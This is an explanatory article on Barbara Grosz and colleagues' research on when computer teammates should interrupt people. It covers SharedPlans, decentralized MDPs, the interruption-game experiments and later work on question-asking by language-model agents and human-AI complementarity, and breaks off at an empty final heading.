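# Barbara Grosz's research on interruptions and information sharing in human-computer teams

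## Why did Grosz treat interruptions as a question about teamwork?

Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard University, studies how computers can talk with people and work alongside them. From about 2007, she and colleagues including Ece Kamar, Ya'akov (Kobi) Gal, Ofra Amir and Krzysztof Gajos studied how to decide when to interrupt a teammate and which information to pass on in tasks shared by a computer and a person. In this work, an interruption is a request or message from one teammate that makes another pause their task.

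Teams often need interruptions, even though they are a nuisance. Kamar, Grosz and Sarne (2007), in *Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities in Collaborative Human-Computer Settings*, gave the example of a driver and a navigation system. The driver can see that the weather has turned. The system needs this information to pick the best route, but it has no sensors, so it has to ask the driver. Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2013), in *Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities for Effective Human-Computer Teamwork*, noted that a system that asks too often distracts the driver from the road, or irritates the driver so much that he or she ignores it or turns it off.

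Grosz approached interruptions as a question about teamwork because she had spent much of the previous two decades working on a theory of what it takes for several parties to do something together. Much of the earlier research on interruptions had started from the attention of a single user.

### From dialogue to joint plans

Grosz's interest in teamwork grew out of her work on language. In the early 1970s she joined a group at the research institute SRI that was building a speech understanding system. To prepare, she collected conversations in which an expert in one room talked an apprentice in another through assembling some equipment. In *Smart Enough to Talk With Us?*, the 2018 text of an award lecture to the Association for Computational Linguistics, Grosz recalls one pattern. The expert said "Assemble the air compressor" and then, half an hour later, "Plug it in," without mentioning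 the compressor in between. Both people understood what "it" meant. The conversation had the same structure as the task, so a computer had to know what the two people were trying to do in order to follow what they said.

Grosz and Candace Sidner first tried to represent those purposes with existing AI planning methods, which described one agent planning alone. They concluded that no sum of single-agent plans would work, although several planning researchers suggested that they just think harder. In 1990 they published SharedPlans, a model of plans that two agents hold together. Grosz and Sarit Kraus then extended it to groups of any size.

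According to the biography printed with her 2013 talk *A Multi-Agent Systems "Turing Challenge"*, Grosz was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence from 1993 to 1995, served at Harvard as dean of science and then as dean of the Radcliffe Institute, and received the Allen Newell Award in 2009. She also started the teaching of ethics within Harvard's computer science courses, according to Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence*.

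### What teammates must intend and believe

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action*, asked what has to be true of the members of a group before one can say that they have a plan together. Their running example is a dinner: Kate will make the appetizer, Dan the lasagna, and the two of them the dessert. They use "recipe" for any way of doing an action, in the kitchen or out of it. A group has a collaborative plan when

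- the members mutually believe that they will follow a certain recipe, which may still have gaps (mutual belief means that everyone believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on);
- each member intends that the group carry out the whole action;
- each member intends that the others succeed at their parts;
- some member or subgroup has a plan for each part, although in a plan still under development some parts may have no owner yet.

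The two conditions in the middle needed a new kind of intention. Planning theories already had *intending to*, as when Dan intends to make lasagna, works out how, and does it. Grosz and Kraus added *intending that*, as when Kate intends that Dan be able to make his lasagna, although she will not cook it herself. This commits her to less than Dan's intention commits him, but she still cannot plan to use the only lasagna pan for her appetizer. She has to be committed to Dan's part as well as to the meal. Grosz and Kraus point out that if she intended only that they make dinner, she could still plan to use the pan, because Dan could make spaghetti instead.

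In this account, a group's plan consists of its members' individual intentions and beliefs, so the theory doesn't require a group mind. No single member has to know the whole recipe. Grosz and Kraus saw a practical advantage in this, because a theory with group mental states seemed to require someone to design all the members together, which is impossible when one of them is a person.

Reasons to help follow from these commitments. By one of the axioms, a member who intends that something be so, does not believe that it is so, and believes that she could bring it about will consider doing so. If Kate thinks that Dan may not manage the main course because he has to fetch his child from child care, she will consider fetching the child. Another axiom brings in cost. Dan will consider helping Kate with her part if

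C(dinner without help) − C(dinner with help) > econ(C(helping))

where C is the cost to Dan and the function econ sets how large the saving has to be, in proportion, to repay the effort. So Dan, who is chopping onions for the lasagna anyway, chops one more for Kate's mushroom puffs. He only *considers* helping at this stage, because the calculation leaves out whatever else he has planned. The costs are also Dan's own. Grosz and Kraus noted that a more charitable helper would look at the costs to the others too, and the later work on interruptions went that way.

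Reasons to inform a teammate also come from the intention that the joint activity succeed. Suppose Dan finds that he cannot make the lasagna. He still intends that he and Kate make dinner, so he will consider anything that might rescue it, most obviously telling her. A rival theory by Cohen, Levesque and Nunes had a stricter rule, under which a member who privately learns that the joint goal is finished or hopeless must tell the others. Grosz and Kraus made telling one option among several, and left designers to weigh the effort of communicating against the effort of recovering from errors. Their looser rule is more useful for studying interruptions, because teammates who had to report everything would never have to decide whether to interrupt.

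The theory also distinguishes teammates from contractors, and most software is like a contractor. If Dan hires Tony to make the noodles, Dan intends for Tony to succeed, but Tony doesn't need to have any intentions about Dan's dinner.

Grosz and Kraus offered all this as a specification for designers, not as a program to run directly. They also set aside how a team member reasons about costs and limited resources. That left open how a teammate in the middle of a job should decide whether speaking up is worth it.

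### Computers as members of the team

Grosz wanted computers to be teammates in this sense. In *What Question Would Turing Pose Today?*, Grosz (2012) proposed a successor to Alan Turing's test, in which a computer succeeds if a questioner cannot tell it from a person. Her version asks whether a computer could work on a team, over the long term and in uncertain conditions, and behave so that the people on the team "will not notice it is not human". Despite this wording, she did not require the computer to act like a person or pass for one, only to act intelligently enough that it does not baffle its teammates. She wrote that this would take, among other things, models of the teammates' knowledge, abilities and preferences, and the ability to share information appropriately: "what with whom and when".

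Grosz did not want a copy of a person because people and computers are good at different things. Her examples were searching large amounts of data, where computers were far ahead, and interpreting photographs and handwriting, where they were behind in 2012. The second example is now out of date because AI models interpret both well. But her case depends only on there being some such difference, and she treated the division of labour as a choice that designers have to make, not as a fixed list. In the 2013 talk, she again set the goal of a division of labour that respects the "complementary strengths" of people and computer agents, and named interruption management as part of her group's work towards it.

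Grosz later put more weight on what happens when a system is a poor partner. One principle she drew from SharedPlans in 2018 is that an agent cannot commit to an activity it knows it cannot do, and she observed that few dialogue systems of the time obeyed it. When her students asked a phone assistant where to get a sprained ankle treated, it returned web pages on how to treat one. Grosz noted that the same failure could be disastrous for a question about a heart attack. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, described the core challenge for AI as building systems that work effectively and safely for people "and the societies in which they live".

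### An assistant that never asked

In 2002 Babaian, Grosz and Shieber presented a computer assistant that searched for bibliographical data while a person wrote an academic paper. By the logic of SharedPlans, the assistant had good reason to ask the writer questions, because a keyword or a choice between two bibliographies would have guided its search, but it asked none. Kamar and colleagues explained in 2013 that the designers had left interruptions out because the system had no well-founded way to manage them and might have interrupted at the wrong time. In *Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities for Effective Teamwork*, Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009) described how an assistant would disrupt the writing if it asked about every paper that matched the writer's keywords. The assistant also has to suspend its search while it asks a question.

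Existing research offered two partial remedies. Eric Horvitz and colleagues had built models that predict how a person will react to a notification, and used the predictions to decide whether the computer should hold it back. Scerri and colleagues studied adjustable autonomy, or when a largely independent program should turn to a person, and decided when to interrupt based on the system's needs. Kamar and colleagues objected that methods like Horvitz's ignore how the person's answer would affect the computer's share of the work, while methods like Scerri's ignore how the question affects the person.

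Suppose a writer and a computer assistant are working towards the same deadline, and a question from the assistant would take four minutes of the writer's time but save the assistant ten. Under a rule that counts only the writer's time, the assistant doesn't ask, and the team misses a chance to save six minutes. If the question would instead take the writer ten minutes and save the assistant four, a rule that counts only the assistant's time leads it to ask, and the team loses six minutes. Counting both gives the right decision in each case. This matters mainly when the computer is doing part of a joint job. With something like an e-mail alert, the computer has no task of its own, so only the user's interest needs to be considered.

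Grosz's group therefore proposed adding up how much an interruption would help and hinder every participant, person or computer, and interrupting when the help outweighs the hindrance. In 2013 Kamar and colleagues called this the first principled approach to treat interruption management as a collaborative activity in this way. Their claim in 2009 was slightly smaller. They acknowledged then that a few models already combined the two sides, though none did so for rapidly changing and uncertain settings.

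### Why an exact answer is out of reach

Weighing the benefits and drawbacks of an interruption requires looking ahead, because the value of an answer depends on what the agent will do with it later and on events that nobody can predict with certainty. The standard tool for such choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to a decision maker, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and the rewards collected along the way. A solution, or policy, assigns an action to every state. When the number of steps is fixed, one can find the best policy by working backwards. At the last step, the best action is the one with the highest reward. At each earlier step, it is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward. The amount of computation grows manageably with the number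 of states and steps.

An MDP has a single decision maker who sees the whole state. A team has several, and they see different things (otherwise nobody would need to ask). The decentralized MDP, or Dec-MDP, covers this case: each member has its own actions and observations, and all of them share one reward. Each member's policy goes from what that member has observed to an action. For a team of two, Kamar and colleagues define the value of a pair of policies, in slightly simplified notation, as

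V(s) = R(s) + Σ T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · V(s′)

Here s is the current joint state and R(s) is the team's reward in it. The two policies pick the actions a₁ and a₂, T is the probability that these actions lead to the next state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The best pair of policies makes V as large as possible. Asking and answering count as actions too, so solving a Dec-MDP would determine exactly when each teammate should interrupt and when each should accept.

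The best joint policy is hard to find. Working backwards one state at a time no longer suffices, because my best action depends on what you will do, which depends on what you have seen, which I do not know. In general, one has to compare combinations of whole policies, one for each team member. Suppose a member has two possible actions at each step and makes one of two possible observations between steps. A policy for five steps has to settle 31 choices, one for each possible sequence of observations, so there are about two billion policies for that member alone. For ten steps there are 1,023 choices, and the number of policies for that member has 308 digits.

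Good algorithms avoid much of that search, but Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that solving Dec-MDPs is NEXP-complete. This places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve every Dec-MDP in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Even with two members, the time can be doubly exponential (an exponential of an exponential) in the worst case. Kamar and colleagues report that finding a policy within a fixed margin of the best is also NEXP-hard.

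If communication had no downside, teammates could tell each other everything at every step, and the team would face the same problem as a single decision maker. That would remove much of the difficulty. But interruptions do have a downside, so Grosz and her colleagues had to look for another feature of the task that would make the calculation manageable.

The methods the researchers could use depended on how much a designer could specify in advance. If the states, probabilities and rewards are known, the problem is *when* to interrupt. Kamar, Gal and Grosz approached it with the NED-MDP, a restricted Dec-MDP for teammates who mostly work apart. Other teams have no such model. Grosz describes the care of children with complex medical conditions, where 12 to 15 providers work over long periods with no one in charge and know very little about each other's detailed plans. The problem there is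 *what* to tell each provider, which became the subject of Amir's research.

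## How can a computer calculate whether an interruption is worth its cost?

Kamar and colleagues developed their method using a board game called the interruption game. A person and a computer agent each move a piece around a six-by-six board, one square per round, for a fixed number of rounds. Each has a goal square. Reaching it earns 10 points, and a new goal then appears on a random square. The goals also move at random between rounds, but never towards the player trying to reach them.

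The person can see both goals, but the agent sees its own goal only at the start. After every round, the agent spreads its probabilities over the squares the goal may have drifted to, so its guess becomes less certain over time. In any round, the agent can interrupt the person to ask where its goal is. Before answering, the person can see the agent's current guess as shading on the board. If the person accepts, the agent learns the goal's current square and both players lose their move for that round. If the person refuses, play continues without penalty. The players share one score, the sum of the points they each earn.

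The game is a simplified version of the writing assistant from 2002. The agent's lost move represents the search that an assistant suspends while it asks, and the person's lost move represents the distraction. Kamar and colleagues chose a game because people learn the rules easily, but the right moment to ask is still hard to calculate. An answer is worth more if the agent has enough rounds left to reach its goal, and asking sets the person back more if they are one step from scoring. The agent also has to consider that it could ask later.

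### Two tasks that rarely touch

Researchers already had ways of simplifying Dec-MDPs, but these relied on assumptions that fail in this game, for example that communication is free or has a fixed cost, or that no member's action ever affects another's task. Here a question stops both players, and the loss depends on where they stand. Kamar and colleagues instead used the fact that the players affect each other *only* when they deal with a question. Their NED-MDP is a Dec-MDP for two members that meets these conditions:

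- The state has two parts, one for each member's task. In the game these are the person's position and goal, and the agent's position and its probabilities for where its own goal is.
- The team's reward is the sum of the rewards from the two tasks.
- Every action is either individual, such as a move on the board, or joint, such as asking and accepting.
- In a round of individual actions, each task changes only with its own member's action and with chance. In a joint round, both members' actions can affect both tasks.

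From these conditions Kamar and colleagues derive a theorem. For any joint policy, the team's value is the sum of the members' values:

V(s₁, s₂) = V₁(s₁, s₂) + V₂(s₁, s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the states of the two tasks, V is the reward the team can expect from now until the end, and V₁ and V₂ are the parts of V from each task. The proof works backwards from the last round, where the value is just the reward, which is a sum by definition. In any earlier round, the value is that round's reward plus the average of the next round's possible values. This is also a sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

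Each member's value still depends on both states, because the person's position affects when the agent should ask. So the theorem alone does not separate the tasks. To separate them, the planner also has to fix which rounds are for moving and which are for a question. Then neither member's actions in the moving rounds change the other's task, and each task becomes an ordinary problem for a single decision maker.

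### How NED-DECOP finds the right round

The algorithm, NED-DECOP, goes through the possible timetables systematically. In the game it works like this:

1. List every possible sequence of individual and joint rounds until the end. With three rounds left there are eight, from "move, move, move" to "ask, ask, ask".
2. Solve the person's task for each sequence. If a question comes in the second round, say, how many points can the person expect by moving as well as possible in the other rounds? Kamar and colleagues call this the query model.
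3. Work through the agent's task, keeping a record of which rounds were joint. At the end of each path, add the person's value for that sequence from step 2. Then go backwards and pick, at each point, the action with the highest total. This is the coordination model.
4. Carry out only the first decision, to move or to ask. Then observe what happened and repeat the calculation in the next round.

The amount of computation is

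(k + 1)^H × Ω + Θ

where H is the number of rounds, k is the number of different joint actions, Ω is the work of solving the query model, and Θ is the work of solving the coordination model. With one joint action there are two options per round, so ten rounds give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. A second joint action would raise this to 59,049. Because Ω counts once for every sequence, the query model should represent the easier of the two tasks. In the game that is the person's, since the person sees everything that matters to it.

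The number of sequences still grows exponentially with the number of rounds, but this is much slower than the doubly exponential growth involved in solving a general Dec-MDP exactly. NED-DECOP achieves this slower growth if at least one member's task is a fully observable MDP. Kamar and colleagues timed it against an exact algorithm on boards of several sizes, and the gap in running time grew as expected from this analysis.

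### Is it worth asking now?

The agent can now calculate the expected benefit of an interruption (EBI):

EBI = Σ b(g) · V(ask, learn g) − max V(move)

The sum runs over all squares g where the agent's goal might be, and b(g) is the probability the agent assigns to each. V(ask, learn g) is the team's value if both players lose a move and the agent learns that its goal is at g. The last term is the team's value after the agent's best ordinary move, including the chance to ask in a later round.

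That chance can change the decision. In the invented example below, only one question is worth asking, and the figures are points gained or lost compared with never asking.

| | Agent | Person | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask now | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Ask two rounds later | +3 | −0.5 | +2.5 |

Asking now is better than never asking, but waiting two rounds is better still, perhaps because the person will have reached a goal by then. The EBI of asking now is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the agent keeps moving. The formulas Kamar and colleagues published in 2009 compared asking now with never asking, so an agent using them would have interrupted at once.

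The person can do a better calculation, because the person knows where the agent's goal is. The actual benefit of an interruption (ABI) uses the true square in place of the average:

ABI = V(ask, learn the true g) − max V(move)

In another constructed example, the agent assigns equal probability to its goal being near or far. If the agent asks and gets an answer, the team can expect to earn 12 points from then on if the goal is near and 6 if it is far. If the agent doesn't ask, the team can expect 8. Then EBI = ½ × 12 + ½ × 6 − 8 = +1, so the agent asks. If the goal is near, the ABI is +4 and the person should accept. If it is far, the ABI is −2 and the person should refuse. EBI is the average of the possible ABIs, weighted by the probabilities the agent assigns, so the agent can have good reason to ask even when the interruption would lower the team's expected score.

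ABI is only partly "actual", because the value without a question (the 8 points) still comes from the agent's beliefs. If the agent is confidently heading for the wrong corner, the team will earn fewer than 8 points, and ABI understates how much the team would gain from an answer.

### An assumption that fails in the game

NED-DECOP is fast partly because the agent plans as if both players observed the same things. In the game they don't, and if they did, the agent would have no reason to ask. Kamar and colleagues defend this simplification by citing theories of teamwork such as SharedPlans, which do not require a teammate to know the details of a partner's plan. The defence is weak because, although Kate can cook with Dan without knowing his recipe, an agent that asks a question has to assume that the other player can see something it cannot.

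The plan therefore leaves out refusals. In the example with the near and far goals, a person who refuses whenever the ABI is negative turns the −2 into 0, because refusing carries no penalty. The request is then worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = +2 to the team, twice what the agent calculated. But if the model includes refusals, Kamar and colleagues note, an agent that loses nothing by a refusal might ask repeatedly until the person gives in. Outside the game, even a refused question takes some attention, so a realistic model needs a penalty for asking as well as for answering.

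Kamar and colleagues sketch an extension that adds "ask, refuse" to the model. The planner goes through the situations possible given the agent's beliefs, works out the decision in each from the person's point of view, and averages the results, weighted by probability. It also has to track which situations the agent cannot tell apart, because the agent must act the same way in all of them. They call the extension straightforward but warn that reasoning about differences in observations would increase the computation exponentially. To keep it manageable, they suggest Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of going through them all.

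They also write that the algorithm decides optimally when to coordinate if teammates observe the same things. This claim seems too strong, because Step 2 values each sequence as a whole, so the plan for later questions cannot adjust to chance events in the person's task. The person's goal may become unreachable next round, and a question would then do the person almost no harm. An optimal planner would include that possibility in the value of waiting. NED-DECOP replans every round, but this does not help if the agent has already interrupted.

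The larger obstacle to practical use is specifying the model. To apply the method to the writing assistant, a designer would have to define both teammates' actions, how each task progresses, and the reward for each task. Kamar and colleagues suggest using the writer's satisfaction with the paragraphs as one reward and the assistant's success in finding the right references as the other. The designer would have to put both rewards on the same scale because the method adds them.

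### Learning part of the model

*Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) replaced some of this handwork with data. In the experiment, a person made sandwiches while a robot arm poured juice in the same small kitchen, and the two could not use the same spot at once. The robot could announce its next step, ask where the person was going, tell the person where to work, or stay silent. Its planner, CommPlan, modeled the task as a partially observable MDP, meaning an MDP in which part of the state is hidden, in this case where the person intended to go next.

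CommPlan learned how people move around the kitchen from twelve recordings of people working without any communication. The researchers set the rest by hand, including a 90% chance that the person answers a question. They also set a penalty for each remark, which was up to 15 points just after the robot had spoken and fell to 1 point after three seconds.

In tests with 15 participants, the team's average reward was −236.4 when the robot used CommPlan, −292.2 when it stayed silent, and −312.2 when it followed hand-written rules for when to speak. The reward penalised delays and collisions, and higher is better. The robot spoke more often with CommPlan than with the hand-written rules (5.4 times against 4.4), so speaking less does not explain CommPlan's advantage over those rules.

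The chance that a person will turn the computer down is central in Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, a method for assistants that offer help unasked. The assistant steps in only if

p(accept) ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p(need) × C_FN)

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of failing to help. If the two costs are equal and the user certainly needs help, a 50% chance of acceptance is enough. If the chance of need is only 25%, the assistant has to be 80% sure that the user will accept.

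### Language models that estimate the value of a question

An assistant built on a large language model can face almost any task, so nobody can write out the states and probabilities in advance. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, let the language model estimate them on the spot. The model first assigns probabilities to the things the user might want. For each candidate question it then predicts the possible answers, and for each answer it estimates the probabilities again. From these figures the agent calculates

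VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(after answer y) − V(now)

where V is the expected result of the best action given what the agent believes. It asks the question with the highest VoI if that exceeds a fixed cost, and otherwise goes ahead with the task.

This has the same form as EBI, the average value over possible answers minus the value without an answer. The language model's estimates replace the hand-built probabilities, but the designer still sets the cost of a question and the value of success. Success was worth 1 point for guessing an animal and 10 for a medical diagnosis. The method looks only one question ahead, and its only alternative to asking is to stop asking and act, so an agent using it in the first constructed example could not decide to wait two rounds.

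Dong and colleagues compared the method with simpler rules, such as asking until the model's reported confidence reaches a set level. The method matched or beat the best-tuned version of these rules in 18 of 20 conditions. In a test with rising question costs, however, it did worse at the top of the range, scoring −0.96 at the highest cost, while an agent that never asked scored 0. If its probabilities are accurate, an agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost should on average do at least as well as one that never asks. The model therefore probably overestimated what it would learn.

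A later test was also discouraging. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tried an adapted version of the calculation with eight language models and simulated customers. They measured the burden on the customer by counting questions, adding extra for those that were hard to read or unnecessary. The adapted version did not reduce the burden, which was 30.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 29.5 when the models could ask freely. A simple limit of one to three questions per task reduced it to 13.7, but the average task score also fell, from 49.4 to 44.7. This is only indirect evidence against the original calculation, because the adapted version weighed how much a question would reveal about the customer's needs, not how much it would improve the result.

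Another option is to train the model to ask well, with no explicit calculation when it decides whether to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) presents one such method, CIGAsk, in which a model practises on a simulated user. The model receives a bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous, and a reward for each question based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. Training replaces the task model, although someone still has to label which practice requests are ambiguous.

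### When waiting pays

Whether an agent should wait to ask a question depends on how fast the answer loses its value. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by withholding a piece of information from language-model agents and supplying it at a set point in the task. On one set of short tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time. The rate was 78% if they learned it a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths, and 39% at seven tenths. Missing information about which data to use kept some of its value until about halfway. The pattern for goals did not appear on a set of longer office tasks, where the agents seldom succeeded even with full instructions. Where this pattern holds, an agent that is unsure of the goal should ask almost immediately, even if the person is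 busy, but it can wait for a better moment to ask about data.

The interruption game also assumes that the agent stops working while it waits for an answer. Many current agents can keep working, and one person may supervise several of them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this case. In each period, an agent can search for the missing information, do other parts of its task, or ask the person a question, which it can withdraw if it finds the answer first. The model applies one penalty for notifying the person and another for the time they spend answering, so even an unanswered question carries a penalty.

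Wang and colleagues found that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works. They also proved that no ranking that scores each agent's question by itself is always optimal, because answering one question delays the others. Their method solves every task and every pair of tasks exactly, and uses the pairs to estimate how much the tasks delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules. Like NED-DECOP, it solves small problems and combines the results, and it needs a model made in advance. They assume that the system knows how likely each search is to succeed and what each delay costs, and that the person's answers are always correct.

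## Do people accept the interruptions that would help the team?

Even a perfectly timed request gains an agent nothing if the person turns it down. To find out how people respond, Kamar, Gal and Grosz had participants play the interruption game with an agent that made requests only when its EBI was positive. Kamar and colleagues first published the results in 2009, and in 2013 they used the same games to try to predict people's answers.

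The 26 participants were between 19 and 46 years old. After a 20-minute tutorial, each played 25 to 35 games of ten rounds, always as the player who can see both goals. Their pay was proportional to their total score. The agent made one request per game, in round 3, 5 or 7. The researchers set the ABI of each request to −1.5, 1.0, 3.5 or 6.0 points, where reaching a goal earns 10. They told participants that their partner was a computer in 540 games and another person in 228. The partner was always a computer, and Harvard's committee on research with human subjects had approved the deception.

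Each game had only one request, so participants did not have to plan for later ones. A participant who wanted the highest score should therefore have accepted every request with a positive ABI and refused the rest. The table gives the percentage of requests that participants accepted.

| ABI of the request | Supposed partner | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (small loss) | Computer | 16% | 16% | 41% |
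| −1.5 (small loss) | Person | 0% | 11% | 44% |
| 1.0 (small gain) | Computer | 27% | 70% | 81% |
| 1.0 (small gain) | Person | 72% | 94% | 100% |
| 6.0 (large gain) | Computer | 91% | 95% | 95% |
| 6.0 (large gain) | Person | 100% | 88% | 100% |

The benefit to the team had the most influence on whether participants accepted a request. They accepted the great majority of requests worth 3.5 or 6 points, whoever they thought was asking, and refused most of the harmful ones. But in round 7 they accepted more than 40% of the harmful requests.

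The partner's supposed identity made a clear difference only when the gain was small. In round 3, participants accepted 72% of small-gain requests from a "person" and 27% from a "computer". Kamar and colleagues concluded that people don't care who is asking if the answer is obvious, but favour other people if it is not. The percentages are rough, because each figure for a "person" is based on an average of only 19 games, but the gap appears in all three rounds.

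Refusing a small share of high-gain requests can lose a team as many points as refusing most small-gain ones. In round 3, participants refused 73% of the "computer's" small-gain requests, and the team lost an average of 0.73 points per request. In round 7, they refused only 21% of its requests worth 3.5 points, and the average loss was the same.

### Giving extra weight to one's own task

The researchers had expected people to make better decisions in the later rounds, when there is less left to calculate. People did accept more of the interruptions that offered a small gain, but they also accepted more of those that led to a small loss. To explain this, the researchers split ABI into the effect on the person's task and the effect on the agent's. A person who answers loses a move, and a lost move tends to matter less near the end of the game.

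Suppose one request takes 3 points from the person and gives the agent 4, while another takes 0.5 and gives 1.5. Both give the team a net gain of 1 point. Someone who gives extra weight to their own task may refuse the first and accept the second. The same person may accept a harmful request late in the game, because the agent bears most of the loss.

The data give this account some support. The effect on the person's own task predicted acceptance better than the effect on the agent's task, but the fit was modest (R² = 0.19, where 1 would be perfect). One participant wrote, "I always wanted the sure thing for myself." Another accepted if the partner was far off course and had enough moves left, unless answering put the participant's own goal at risk.

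This surprised Kamar and colleagues, because participants earned money only from the joint score. The researchers suggested two possible causes, distrust of computers and the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they already have. Distrust of computers cannot be the whole explanation, because acceptance of harmful requests also rose from 0% to 44% when the partner was supposedly a person.

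A simpler possibility is that participants found it harder to judge how an interruption would help the agent. They could see how far they were from their own goal but had to imagine what the agent would do with an answer, so they may have relied on what they could estimate. The experiment does not distinguish this difficulty from a preference for one's own task. An agent that displayed the expected gain to the team would help a person who finds the calculation hard, but might not persuade someone who cares more about their own goal.

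### Predicting the answer

In 2013 Kamar and colleagues trained two kinds of simple machine-learning model to predict whether a participant would accept an interruption. Naive Bayes treats each feature of the situation as separate evidence, while the perceptron learns a weight for each feature. The features included the round, the players' distances from their goals, the supposed partner, and the ABI with its two parts. General models learned from all participants' games, and each personal model learned from one participant's games.

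| Method of prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always predict the most common answer | 71% |
| Predict "accept" if ABI is positive | 82% |
| Personal model, all features | 77% |
| Personal model, only the two parts of ABI | 84% |
| Best general model, all features | 85% |
| Mixture of general and personal models | 88% |

Without the calculated benefits, the best general model's accuracy dropped from 85% to 80%, below that of the simple ABI rule. The personal models did better with two features than with all of them, probably because they had an average of only 27 games to learn from. For each prediction, the mixture used whichever model had done better on the other data. Its error rate was 12%, compared with 18% for the ABI rule, but Kamar and colleagues did not report how well any of the models predicted the answers of people whose games were not in the training data.

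The experiment was also limited because the agent could ask only once per game. Under that rule, a simpler algorithm from 2007 would have made the same decisions as NED-DECOP, so the games with people did not test NED-DECOP's main advantage, which is planning around several possible interruptions. They also did not show whether people lose patience with repeated requests. In addition, there were many games but few participants. The statistical tests compared matched pairs of games, so each participant's habits affected many comparisons, and the very small p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are.

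No agent used the predictions to decide when to ask, which Kamar and colleagues described as a later step in the design. Such an agent would need to consider a question's benefit as well as its chance of acceptance. If it considered only acceptance, it would rank a harmful question in round 7 (41% accepted) above a helpful one in round 3 (27%).

### Training AI for the team's result

Kamar moved to Microsoft Research, where she worked with Eric Horvitz and others on a related question: how should one train an AI model if a person will do part of the work? In the setting studied by Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, a model looks at a case and either answers alone or pays a cost to consult a person. The usual approach is to make the model as accurate as possible and then work out when it should ask. Wilder and colleagues trained both parts together, to maximise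 the average of

q × (u(answer after asking) − c) + (1 − q) × u(model's own answer)

where q is 1 if the model asks and 0 if it doesn't, u is the value of the final answer, and c is the cost of asking. Under joint training, the model's own accuracy matters little on cases that it will pass to the person, so it can concentrate on the others.

When the task was classifying galaxies, joint training reduced the total loss (errors plus a penalty for asking) by 21% to 73%, depending on the penalty, for the simplest models that calculated the value of asking. For more complex models of the same kind, it reduced the loss by at most about 15%. When the task was detecting the spread of breast cancer in tissue images, joint training reduced the loss by up to 20% for the simplest models, but usually by about 2% or not at all for more complex ones.

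The cancer results show how a model can complement people. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the images. The jointly trained model made no errors in that group, while the separately trained one had an error rate of 29%. But the jointly trained model made more errors than the other on images where the pathologists were almost perfect. The group held only about 13 of the 127 images. Wilder and colleagues also used recorded answers, so nobody could refuse a question or find it annoying.

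Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, a paper that Kamar co-wrote, reversed the roles. Here the AI gives advice, and the person either accepts it or does the task alone. They assumed that the person accepts if

AI's confidence ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

where a is the person's own accuracy, λ is the cost of doing the task oneself, and β is the penalty for a mistake. If the person is always right, the task costs 0.5 and a mistake costs 1, the threshold is 75%. Any accuracy that the AI has below that level is wasted, because the person will redo the work.

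Bansal and colleagues then trained models for the team's expected utility. On data about deaths in hospital, this raised expected utility from 0.694 to 0.760, while the AI's accuracy fell slightly, from 88.1% to 87.7%. But expected utility rises with the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. When they scored the decisions as right or wrong, the team's utility fell from 0.800 to 0.765. Their argument that the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate holds in principle, but on this dataset the training did not lead to better decisions. The calculation also assumes a rational user who trusts the AI's stated confidence. The participants in the interruption game chose least rationally when the gains were small, which is also where a threshold matters most.

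### Do teams beat their better member?

The broadest recent evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, who combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The teams outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The researchers' 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found that teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse on the same comparison.

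Teams did better when the person and the AI divided the work, which fits Grosz's emphasis on complementary strengths. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this comparison is exploratory and does not show that dividing the work caused the better results. They also relied on AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, with only small checks by people.

The average deficit is not evidence against asking a teammate for missing information, because a team can be compared with the AI alone only on tasks the AI can do alone. The agent in the interruption game needed a fact that only the person had. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) showed mathematically that whether a team making joint judgments can outperform both its members depends on their ability to identify and correct each other's errors. In seven clinical case studies,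 they found a "dominance trap", in which an AI that performs much better than people can discourage them from correcting it.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups combining medical professionals and AI systems made more accurate diagnoses than either did alone. The study covered more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. The professionals and the AI systems made different errors, which tended to cancel out.

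Practice may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 earlier studies and found tentative evidence that teams did better when people learned how their decisions had turned out. When people received this feedback, explanations from the AI were associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone, and with worse results when they did not.

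### Assistants that interrupt programmers

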